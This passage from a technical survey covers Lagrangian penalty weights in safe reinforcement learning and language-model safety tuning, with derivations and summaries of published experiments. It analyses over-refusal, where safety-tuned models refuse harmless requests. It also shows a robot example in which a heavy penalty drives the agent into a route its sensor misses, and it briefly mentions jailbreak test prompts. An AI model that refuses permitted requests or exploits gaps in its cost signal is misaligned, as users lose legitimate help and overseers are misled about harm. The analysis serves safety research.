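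$$\dot p = 6 - 3\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\,(3p - 1)$$

A dot means the rate of change over training time. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot p + 9\alpha\left(p - \tfrac13\right) = 0$$

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. p and λ swing forever around 1/3 and 2, unless they start at exactly those values. The multiplier rises as long as the robot is over budget, so it peaks just when the cost has come down to the budget. λ is then too high, and it pushes the cost well below the budget before λ falls enough to let the cost rise again.

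Stooke and colleagues saw this quarter-cycle delay in real training runs in 2020. They recognised it from control engineering, which studies devices such as thermostats that adjust their output according to measured error. The standard rule for λ is an integral controller, meaning that it responds only to the accumulated error, and poorly tuned integral controllers are known to oscillate. In most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, the rule made the cost oscillate or overshoot the limit and settle slowly.

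They replaced it with a PID rule, which combines proportional, integral and derivative control:

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\; K_P\,(C - d) + K_I\, I + K_D\, D\}$$

I is the accumulated excess cost, which can't fall below zero, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. Each of the three constants sets the strength of one term. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the standard method.

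For the robot, adding the proportional term changes the equation to

$$\ddot p + 9K_P\,\dot p + 9K_I\left(p - \tfrac13\right) = 0$$

The new middle term damps the swings, so p settles at 1/3 and λ at 2. The robot ends with a single randomised policy that has a return of 16 and a cost of exactly 2. The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term is zero once the robot's cost equals the budget, and only the accumulated total can then hold λ at 2.

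In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, proportional control damped the cost swings of a four-legged button-pressing robot at cost limits from 50 to 200. It did this without the loss of return that a fast-changing multiplier caused. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even before the cost reaches the limit, and in one test it removed the overshoot.

### Newer ways to damp it

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID control depends too much on well-chosen constants. They instead use active disturbance rejection control, another engineering technique, which estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than λ, such as noise or the agent's own learning, and adjusts λ to cancel them. They also replace the budget with a target that starts at the agent's current cost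 and falls smoothly to the budget, so λ doesn't jump at the start of training.

They report that this cuts the share of training in which the agent breaks the limit by up to 74%, the size of the violations by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. All three figures match a single comparison with PID control, in which a racing car has to reach a goal and one constant is set to the best of three values. With the settings in their main comparison, the same algorithm achieves smaller reductions on the same task.

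| Racing car task, PPO | PID | ADRC, main comparison | ADRC, best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training over the limit | 72.3% | 47.1% | 20.4% |
| Size of violations | 27.1 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| Average cost | 49.0 | 30.1 | 15.4 |

In the test that varied the constant, the PID agent was over the limit 79.3% of the time, and the 74% reduction is relative to that figure. The improvement also depends on the learning algorithm. With TD3 on the same task, the share of training over the limit fell only from 73.3% to 71.2%. The method did better than PID control in every row of the main comparison, but the headline reductions are not typical.

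Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the multiplier λ, which falls once an agent is within its limit. Reward then dominates again, and the agent drifts back over the limit. They add a second multiplier that grows whenever a search near the agent's chosen action finds another action with a sufficiently lower predicted violation. This multiplier doesn't fall when the search finds nothing, so it still pushes the agent towards safety if the agent crosses the limit again. On Ant with a limit of 25, SAC with the standard rule had an average return of 1,331 and an average cost of 22.1, each with a standard deviation larger than its average. With the second multiplier, the average return was 2,886 and the average cost 7.0, and the return varied far less.

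### Fixed and adjusted weights compared

Spoor and colleagues compared a fixed λ* with the standard rule and the PID rule on all eight tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten seeds. They counted a method as best if it had the highest average return among those whose average cost met the limit. The table gives the return for six of the sixteen combinations of task and limit, with the cost in brackets and the best method in bold.

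| Task and limit | Fixed λ* | Standard rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | **43.4** (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | **6.6** (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8 (25.48) | 22.8 (25.52) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Button, 10 | 0.28 (11.4) | **0.47** (7.8) | 3.83 (15.6) |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | **3,332** (18.6) |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | **4,089** (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |

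Across all sixteen, the standard rule was best seven times, the PID rule six times and the fixed weight twice. In the remaining case, Goal with a limit of 25, no method met the limit. Several of the wins are too narrow to mean much. On Circle with a limit of 10, for example, the fixed weight led by 1 point of return, while the standard deviations were 3 to 5 points.

The standard rule met the limit most reliably, in twelve of the sixteen cases compared with nine for each of the others. Where it missed, its cost never exceeded the limit by more than 11%. It also took much less training than finding a fixed λ*, which required a sweep of 250 runs per task, because an adjusted multiplier reaches its value within a single run.

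This comparison is a poor test of damping because the PID rule's proportional term was very weak. Spoor and colleagues set both $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.0001 and $K_D$ to zero. With equal constants, the proportional term only adds the latest excess a second time, which provides almost no damping. Stooke and colleagues had used values of $K_P$ from 0.1 to 1.

The small $K_I$ may also explain the worst miss in the table, the PID rule's cost of 27.5 on Goal with a limit of 10. If λ changed once per batch of 20,000 steps, each run had 1,750 updates. An excess of 17.5 would then add only about 3 to λ over the whole run, but λ needed to reach roughly 4.67. Training may have ended before λ grew large enough. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one PID setting.

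Given how much the runs varied, they ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. That could help the delivery robot, because at a limit of 1 a range of multipliers is optimal, and any λ inside that range keeps the robot within the original limit of 2. But Liu and colleagues' Hopper results show that a stricter limit can also backfire.

Adjusting the multiplier during training had a clearer advantage in a comparison from outside robotics. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained agents to run a simulated nuclear power plant. The agent earns reward for matching the plant's output to electricity demand, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which either of two coolant temperatures is outside its limit. They tried five fixed weights and a learned pair of multipliers, one for each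 temperature. The score is the reward minus the number of violations, and values nearer zero are better.

| Weight | Time in violation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.98% | −1,600 |
| 0.2 | 9.23% | −746 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |
| Learned | 0.15% | −252 |

Violations fell steeply up to a weight of 0.3 and then levelled off. They rose slightly between 0.4 and 0.5, by fewer than 4 steps in an episode of 2,250. This is consistent with the theory, because the earlier error bound allows a rise of that size once the combined shortfall reaches about 0.4 points.

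Sun and colleagues' rule only ever raises the multipliers, even though their budget is above zero. They chose this to stop the agent from switching back and forth between safe and unsafe policies, but such a rule can lower the return. With a budget of 2, the delivery robot's λ would climb to 2 and stay there. The robot's behaviour would no longer cycle, and it would take the edge on every trip, for a return of 14 instead of the 16 it averages when λ can fall.

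The learned multipliers ended up close to 0.4 and 0.5, so their final values don't explain why they did better than fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.5. Both started at zero and rose slowly, which let the agent learn to follow demand before the penalty became heavy. That fits the explanation that a heavy weight does the most damage early in training. But each temperature also had its own multiplier, whereas the fixed-weight agents seem to have used one value for both, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference helped.

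## Language models: the same trade-off with a reference model

Tuning a language model to answer risky questions involves the same trade-off as routing the delivery robot, because the most helpful answer may also be the most harmful. Developers usually train the model on example answers first and then tune it by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the situation is a request x, the action is a whole answer y, and the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. A reward model scores each answer's helpfulness, r(x,y), and a cost model scores its harmfulness, c(x,y). Both learn from people's judgements.

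A model tuned on these scores alone may drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it was when tuning started. The tuned model maximises

$$R(\pi) - \lambda\, C(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the tuned model gives more probability to answers that the reference model rarely gives. The weight β is positive and doesn't depend on λ.

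### A formula for the best policy

With this extra term, the best policy has an explicit formula. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that it is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big((r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

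$$r - \lambda c = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\lambda}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z_\lambda$$

Substituting this into the objective turns the score of any policy π on request x into

$$\beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals $\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only optimal policy.

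The formula also gives the exact rate at which cost falls. Let $C_\lambda(x)$ be the average cost of the answers to x. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log \pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{C_\lambda(x) - c(x,y)}{\beta}$$

Raising λ therefore makes an answer rarer if its cost is above average and more common if its cost is below average. Multiplying both sides by $c\,\pi_\lambda$ and adding up over all answers gives

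$$\frac{dC_\lambda}{d\lambda} = -\frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{\beta}$$

The variance can't be negative, so the cost never rises as λ increases, and it falls fastest when the model's answers differ most in harmfulness. As with other extra terms that don't depend on λ, the guarantee about return applies only to the return minus the divergence penalty.

### Three answers to a risky request

Suppose a request has three possible answers and β = 1. The table gives each answer's probability under the reference model, its two scores, and its share of the tuned model's answers at three values of λ.

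| Answer | Reference | r | c | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 50% | 4 | 3 | 81% | 3% | 0% |
| Limited help | 30% | 3 | 0.5 | 18% | 89% | 17% |
| Refusal | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1% | 8% | 83% |

At λ = 2, for example, full help has a penalised score of 4 − 6 = −2 and a weight of 0.5 × e⁻² = 0.07. Limited help has a weight of 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and refusal a weight of 0.2. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.48 gives the shares.

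As λ rises from 0 to 2 to 10, the average cost falls from 2.53 to 0.53 to 0.08, and the average reward falls from 3.80 to 2.79 to 0.51. At λ = 0, the cost falls by 0.96 per unit of λ. This rate peaks at about 1.6 near λ = 0.6, where the model gives full and limited help equally often, and falls to 0.19 at λ = 2.

Without the divergence penalty, the model would switch abruptly from full to limited help at λ = 0.4 and from limited help to refusal at λ = 6. With the penalty, the most common answer changes at about 0.6 and 6.8. These values are higher because in each case the reference model assigns a higher probability to the more harmful of the two answers.

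*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the formula to split tuning into two steps. The first step tunes the reference model on reward alone, with divergence weight β. The second step tunes the resulting model on safety alone, with divergence weight β/λ. In the example, the first step gives the shares at λ = 0. The second multiplies them by exp(−2c) and rescales them to give the shares at λ = 2.

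With a budget of 2, the robot's routes tied at the optimal multiplier, so training at that weight could produce the wrong route. The divergence penalty also prevents this problem, because each λ then has a single best policy and the average cost changes continuously with λ. The average cost meets a budget of 1 at λ = 1.115, where the model gives full help 21% of the time. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) relies on this property to compute the optimal multiplier first and then tune the model once at that fixed weight.

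### The limits at zero and infinity

At λ = 0, the best policy reweights the reference model towards higher reward, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, whereas a pure reward maximiser would always give full help. If two answers have the same reward, their odds are the same as in the reference model, however harmful one of them is. The policy changes smoothly as λ rises from zero, so a tiny penalty has only a tiny effect, whereas for the robot any positive λ was enough to rule out the reckless route.

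As λ goes to infinity, compare an answer y with a less harmful answer y′. Their odds are

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y)}{\pi_\lambda(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\; e^{(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta}\; e^{-\lambda (c(y) - c(y'))/\beta}$$

and the last factor shrinks to zero. With a limit on the length of answers there are finitely many of them, so only the lowest-cost answers that the reference model can give survive. The limiting policy is the reference model restricted to those answers, and it still has the tilt towards reward. In the example, only refusal has a cost of zero, so refusal takes everything.

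If several answers share the lowest cost, reward shifts probability among them but doesn't give it all to one. Suppose three quarters of the reference model's refusals are blunt, with a reward of 0, and the rest suggest a safe alternative, with a reward of 2. In the limit, the model suggests an alternative 71% of the time, whereas a pure maximiser would always suggest one.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

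Without a divergence penalty, dividing R − λC by 1 + λ leaves the best policy unchanged. With one, it doesn't, unless the developer divides β as well. If β stays fixed, the exponent becomes

$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{(1+\lambda)\,\beta} \;\longrightarrow\; -\frac{c}{\beta}$$

as λ grows. The limiting policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(-c/\beta)$, which gives about 6% full help, 45% limited help and 49% refusal in the example. This policy ignores reward completely and still gives some harmful answers, because the pull towards the reference model never becomes negligible.

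The divided form can make harm more common as λ rises. Suppose a harmless request has a good answer with r = 4 and c = 0 and an abusive one with r = 0 and c = 1, and the reference model gives each half the time. At λ = 0 the model is abusive 1.8% of the time, because the good answer has the higher reward. As λ grows, the abusive share rises towards 27% because the divided form gives reward less weight, whereas under the undivided form it falls towards zero.

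In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) train in the divided form. They add half of the divergence penalty to the reward signal and half to the cost signal, so after the division by 1 + λ, the penalty's weight is β/2 at every λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, keeps the division. The different limit probably matters little in the original experiments, because β was 0.1 and so the weight was 0.05. With that weight, the limiting model in the three-answer example would refuse more than 99.99% of the time.

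### The first adjusted multiplier for a language model

Dai and colleagues tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The researchers used the rankings and labels to train a cost model that gives harmful answers positive scores. Training adjusted λ to keep the average cost below a limit, which was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

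The annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation requests harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When people compared the two models' answers head to head, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher on helpfulness and 238 higher on harmlessness. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The improvement isn't due to the multiplier alone, since each round also brought new human judgements, and later rounds added requests that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

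A separate test compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness over harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the adjusted multiplier did.

The fixed weight alone can't explain that last result. A perfectly trained fixed-weight model has the highest reward, after the divergence penalty is subtracted, among models whose cost is no higher. Another model can beat it on both reward and cost only by moving further from the reference model. The fixed-weight runs may have stayed closer to the reference model or trained less well, or GPT-4's judgements may have differed from the reward and cost scores.

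### Newer tests of the penalty weight

Chittepu and colleagues tested the weight λ without retraining the language model. They had Llama-3.2-3B write 20 answers to each request and picked the one with the highest r − λc. This is plain maximisation over a fixed list, so raising λ can't raise the average cost of the chosen answers. They also estimated the λ that would meet each of several budgets.

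| λ | Average cost | Cost removed per unit of λ since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.50 | |
| 0.07 | −3.64 | 2.1 |
| 0.27 | −3.89 | 1.2 |
| 0.61 | −4.13 | 0.72 |
| 1.66 | −4.38 | 0.23 |
| 17.37 | −4.52 | 0.009 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.61 reduced the cost by 0.63, but the next 16.8 units reduced it by only 0.39. No value of λ met a budget of −5. Once λ is large, the procedure already picks nearly the least harmful of the 20 answers, and raising λ further can't add a less harmful one to the list.

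Chittepu and colleagues then compared weights of 0, 0.6 and 2 on 1,024 test requests, with separate reward and cost models as judges. The answers were highly harmful at 0. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 2 made them less helpful and only marginally less harmful. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, both scores stayed almost the same at all three weights. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini merging helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges. That is plausible, but the other judges were trained on the same kind of preference data as the scores used to pick the answers, so they may have detected differences that an ordinary reader would hardly notice.

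*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) first tunes a model with λ fixed at 2, then adjusts λ over only 20 more training steps. Looser limits produced models that were both more helpful and more harmful, as the theory predicts.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) for a large fixed weight that applies only to the excess of average cost over a limit. They prove that a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the excess below ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative return. If returns can be as low as −R_max, the weight has to be twice as large.

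Their experiments compared a weight tuned between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. The test prompts included jailbreaks, which are written to get round a model's safety training. With the tuned weight, nearly half of the previously unsafe answers to the jailbreaks met the safety threshold. At 30, every answer met it, but many became much less helpful, including some that were already safe.

The optimum doesn't explain that loss, because every weight above the optimal multiplier gives this kind of objective the same best policies, and those policies use the whole budget if the limit binds. A model whose answers all stay below the threshold has overshot the optimum, probably because a weight of 30 makes each correction during training very large.

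### Why models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. One explanation is that λ is too large, and another is that the cost model mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones. The tilted-policy formula shows how the two interact. Suppose answering a harmless request earns Δ more reward than refusing, and the cost model wrongly gives the answer a cost that is e higher than the refusal's. The odds of refusing are

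$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(\text{refuse})}{\pi_\lambda(\text{answer})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda e - \Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

If the cost model is right, e is zero and λ has no effect. In that case, with β = 1, Δ = 4 and a reference model that refuses 10% of the time, the tuned model refuses 0.2% of the time at every λ. If e is 1, it refuses 1.5% of the time at λ = 2 and 98% at λ = 10. The refusal rate depends on λ and e only through their product, so halving e has the same effect as halving λ.

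For clearly harmless requests, then, a large weight does damage only through the cost model's mistakes. For requests with a small real risk, a large weight can make the model refuse even when the costs are correct. In the three-answer example, it refuses 83% of the time at λ = 10. If developers think limited help is the right answer there, the weight is too large.

Pandit and colleagues mostly blame the cost model. In their test of 1,000 labelled answers, Dai and colleagues' cost model correctly marked all 534 unsafe answers, but it also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. Its accuracy was 58%, far below the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported for their own models. Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival cost model, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

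They trace the errors to the rankings. If annotators rank one safe answer as slightly worse than another, training pushes the worse answer's cost up, possibly above zero. In their worked example, five answers per request are enough to cause this. But the example fixes the better answer's cost at −0.9. If that cost can fall too, then costs of −5 for the worse answer and −10 for the better one, for example, fit both the ranking and the safety labels. The rankings may still cause errors in practice, but they don't make errors unavoidable.

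A cost model that marks nearly everything as unsafe does not necessarily cause over-refusal, because e is the difference between two scores. If the cost model overestimates the cost of answers and refusals by the same amount, the errors cancel at any fixed λ. An adjusted λ is more vulnerable, because the inflated average cost looks like a breach of the budget and drives λ up.

Pandit and colleagues' results on XSTest suggest that the errors largely cancelled out. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests with alarming wording and 200 harmful ones. Human reviewers found that a model trained by Dai and colleagues' method correctly answered 221 of the harmless requests and correctly refused 179 of the harmful ones. The disputed cost model accepted only 18 of the 250 responses to harmless requests and 14 of the 200 responses to harmful ones, about 7% of each, so it rejected refusals about as often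 as answers. The model that Pandit and colleagues trained with their own cost model and penalty correctly answered 225 of the harmless requests, only four more than the model trained by Dai and colleagues' method.

They also replaced the cost model and the training objective separately, and had people judge the resulting models on a mix of ordinary and jailbreak prompts. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

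| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe but unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 4.8% |
| Dai and colleagues | Fixed penalty on excess | 70.3% | 63.0% | 7.3% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 9.7% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Fixed penalty on excess | 93.6% | 90.3% | 3.3% |

The new cost model improved safety more than the new objective did. But on its own it doubled the share of safe but unhelpful answers, which would include any needless refusals. That share fell below its starting point only when both the cost model and the objective changed. Because some of the prompts were harmful, the share is only a rough guide to over-refusal, but it doesn't support the view that a better cost model is enough.

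Over-refusal can also arise without a multiplier. The formula treats each request separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all requests, so learning to refuse one can affect others. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless phrases in harmful training requests. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can signal an attack but are harmless in ordinary writing about databases. A model trained on harmful requests and a general collection of harmless ones refused many harmless requests. Training with harmless examples built around the same trigger phrases led to far fewer of these refusals and still made the model safer.

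A developer can narrow down why a model refuses a harmless request by comparing the cost scores of a good answer and a refusal. If the answer has the higher cost, correcting the cost model or lowering λ will help. If the costs are equal, the training examples are the more likely cause, and neither change addresses the problem directly.

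## When a larger multiplier does not mean less harm

The monotonicity proof shows that raising λ can't raise an optimal agent's total cost. This guarantees no increase in harm only if the cost signal registers the real harm, the average fairly summarises costs that vary from run to run, and the agent doesn't avoid one hazard by running into another. Any of these conditions can fail even if the agent is optimal.

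### A route that the sensor misses

Suppose the yard also has a seventh route, through a covered passage where the delivery robot's pedestrian sensor doesn't work. This route has a return of 11 and a measured cost of 0, but it does as much harm as driving 5 metres among pedestrians. On the other six routes, the measured cost equals the true harm.

| Range of λ | Best route | Measured cost | True harm |
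|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 2 | Straight | 4 | 4 |
| Between 2 and 3 | Edge | 1 | 1 |
| Above 3 | Passage | 0 | 5 |

The passage scores 11 at every λ and the edge scores 14 − λ, so the passage overtakes the edge once λ exceeds 3. The measured cost falls as λ passes 2 and again as it passes 3, but the true harm goes from 4 to 1 and then to 5. The heaviest penalties therefore lead to more harm than a very light one. The harmless detour is no longer the best route at any λ, because the passage has the same measured cost and 3 more reward. The early crash had a similar cause, since the signal there stopped counting when the episode ended.

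The size of the measurement error limits the damage. Suppose the true harm H is never below the measured cost C and never more than ε above it. Then for any multiplier μ larger than λ,

$$H_\mu \;\le\; C_\mu + \varepsilon \;\le\; C_\lambda + \varepsilon \;\le\; H_\lambda + \varepsilon$$

so the heavier penalty can add at most ε to the true harm. In the yard ε is 5, and the harm rises by 4 when λ goes from 2.5 to 4.

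A defender of penalties can reply that the designer should fix the signal, and that even a poor signal may be enough. Suppose the sensor registers a cost of m in the passage. The robot then prefers the passage to the edge when λ is above 3/(1 − m), and the detour to the passage when λ is above 3/m. If m is more than 0.5, which is a tenth of the true harm, the robot never takes the passage at any λ. If m is only 0.1, the robot takes the passage when λ is between about 3.3 and 30, but above 30 it takes the detour and harms nobody. A heavier penalty can make up for a hazard that the signal undercounts, but no penalty is heavy enough if the signal misses the hazard completely.

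Adjusting λ according to the real harm doesn't remove a blind spot either. Suppose the designer raises λ whenever injury reports exceed a budget of 0.5, while the robot still learns from the faulty sensor. Once λ passes 3, the robot takes the passage on every trip. Each trip exceeds the budget, so λ grows forever without changing the route.

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) divide the work this way, training agents in a learned simulator that predicts costs but adjusting λ using the costs of real episodes. They point out that this choice of λ is unaffected if the simulator misjudges every cost by the same factor. The predictions were good enough to be useful: on one StarCraft task, a team that weighted cost as much as reward incurred less than half the cost of a team that ignored it, and won more battles. With five times that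 weight on cost, the agents avoided combat and won none.

### Costs learned from people's judgements

Many hazards have no sensor, so designers learn a cost signal from people's judgements. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) tested how well such a signal matches the real one. They trained a cost model on comparisons between episodes and on safe-or-unsafe labels, as Dai and colleagues had done for language models. They then trained simulated robots with a multiplier on this learned cost and measured the benchmark's own cost separately.

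| Task and true limit | Trained on true cost | Trained on learned cost | Trained on corrected learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push, 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button, 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The agents in the third column exceeded the true limit by 20% to 35%. Li and colleagues infer from the steady costs late in training that these agents had met the limit they were given, which applied to the learned cost. On three walking and running tasks, the true costs were much closer to the limit of 5, ranging from 4.91 to 5.89.

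They attribute the gap to the cost model, which learns from comparisons which episode is worse, but not by how much. One collision often leads to more, so a few episodes have much higher true costs than the rest, while the learned costs are spread more evenly. Suppose nine episodes have a true cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 160. The average is 25, which exceeds a limit of 20. A cost model could give the nine safe episodes −1 each and the unsafe one +2. It would rank and label every episode correctly, but its average would be −0.7, which is below its limit of zero.

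The correction in the last column pushes the scores of unsafe episodes further above zero, which restores some of the missing weight. The correction lowered the return by 3% on Goal and Button and by 22% on Push. Labelling new episodes during training also helped. Without this, the corrected method ended at 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both above the limit. All these results assume that the labels are correct.

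The study also contains evidence in favour of heavier penalties. When Li and colleagues trained the uncorrected method on Goal with stricter limits, its true cost fell, though it lost more return than the corrected method. The learned cost was too low but still reflected some of the harm.

A complete blind spot is more likely if the training data contain no unsafe examples. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) proposes a method for inferring constraints from such data. On four tasks, the method reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Its violation scores ranged from 0.042 to 0.093, compared with 0.140 to 0.209 for an earlier method.

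For language models, Pandit and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues' cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. It scored an answer as unsafe even though the answer refused to help with social engineering and called it "dangerous and unethical". They warn that a harmful answer without such words could pass as safe. A heavy penalty would then favour that answer, as it favours the passage. However, both answers in their main table of examples show the opposite mistake, a safe answer marked as unsafe, which can cause over-refusal.

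### A small certain cost or a rare disaster

Suppose the signal is perfect, and the robot can choose between two routes that each have a return of 14. One always has a cost of 1. The other has a cost of 100 on one trip in a hundred and no cost otherwise. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both score 14 − λ at every λ. If the risky route had a return of 14.1, the robot would prefer it however large λ was.

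Designers who care about the difference can limit the worst part of the distribution instead of the average. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. If X is the cost of one run,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_X^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F_X^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction u of runs do not exceed. With α = 0.1, the steady route has a CVaR of 1. The risky route's worst tenth of trips includes every disaster, so its CVaR is 0.01 × 100/0.1 = 10. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts this measure in place of expected cost in the constrained problem. If the robot maximises R − λ·CVaR, it prefers the steady route at every positive λ.

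The monotonicity proof still applies, because it only requires that each policy have one fixed number. So a heavier weight on CVaR can't raise an optimal agent's CVaR, but it can raise the average cost. If the steady route always had a cost of 5, its CVaR would be 5 and the robot would still choose it over the risky route, even though its average cost would be five times the risky route's.

CVaR also ignores how costs are spread within the worst tenth, so a 10% chance of a cost of 10 has the same CVaR as a 1% chance of a cost of 100. It is harder to train with because the CVaR of a run isn't a sum of costs from each step, so the designer can't just subtract λ times the cost from each reward. A rare disaster may not occur in test trips at all.

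### Tails in trained agents

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested agents trained on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25. They ran each agent for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of its ten worst episodes. Of the agents in the table, one used Constrained Policy Optimization, one used SAC with an adjusted multiplier, and the others used Tetteh and Fleming's method, which puts a fixed weight on predicted tail cost.

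| Task and method | Return | Average cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, Constrained Policy Optimization | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Push, tail penalty | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| HalfCheetah, adjusted multiplier | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah, tail penalty | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker2d, tail penalty | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

The first two agents would pass an ordinary benchmark test because their average costs are below 25. On Push, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is about ten times the overall average, so almost all of the cost came from those episodes.

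They then tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint on Goal. As the penalties grew heavier, return fell towards zero, but cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. This is the clearest case here of a heavier penalty failing to reduce harm. However, a robot that hardly moved would presumably have a low cost, so the penalised agents were probably poorly trained and far from optimal. The rises don't contradict the monotonicity result, because the agents learned from predicted or recent costs, while the test measured complete episodes. Each setting had only one training run.

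The tail was much easier to control on running tasks. The tail penalty kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every run on three of the four tasks. Penalising average cost did the same on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. They suggest that control depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. But all their successes were in running tasks and all their failures in navigation, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the results.

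The success of the average-cost version supports a good reply from the defender. If costs are never negative, the worst fraction α of runs can't contain more than the whole of the cost, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\alpha}$$

An average cost of 2.5 or less therefore guarantees that the worst tenth stays within 25. The designer can control the tail with an ordinary multiplier if she sets a strict enough budget and the agent meets it.

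She can also change what the signal counts. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the signal to 1 − δ/(T + 1) for each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) for each safe one, over T + 1 steps. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the average total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, and the probability of having any unsafe step can't exceed that expected number. This is stricter than necessary to keep the probability at or below δ. A policy that enters danger on one trip in a thousand and stays there for 50 steps averages 0.05 unsafe steps per trip, so it breaks a limit of δ = 0.01 although its failure probability is only 0.001.

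The two routes tie only because the designer gave the disaster a cost of 100. If she thinks it is worse than a hundred small incidents, she should simply give it a higher cost. Expected cost is then a sensible summary again, provided she can identify the disaster and assign it a cost.

### A limit on every answer or every state

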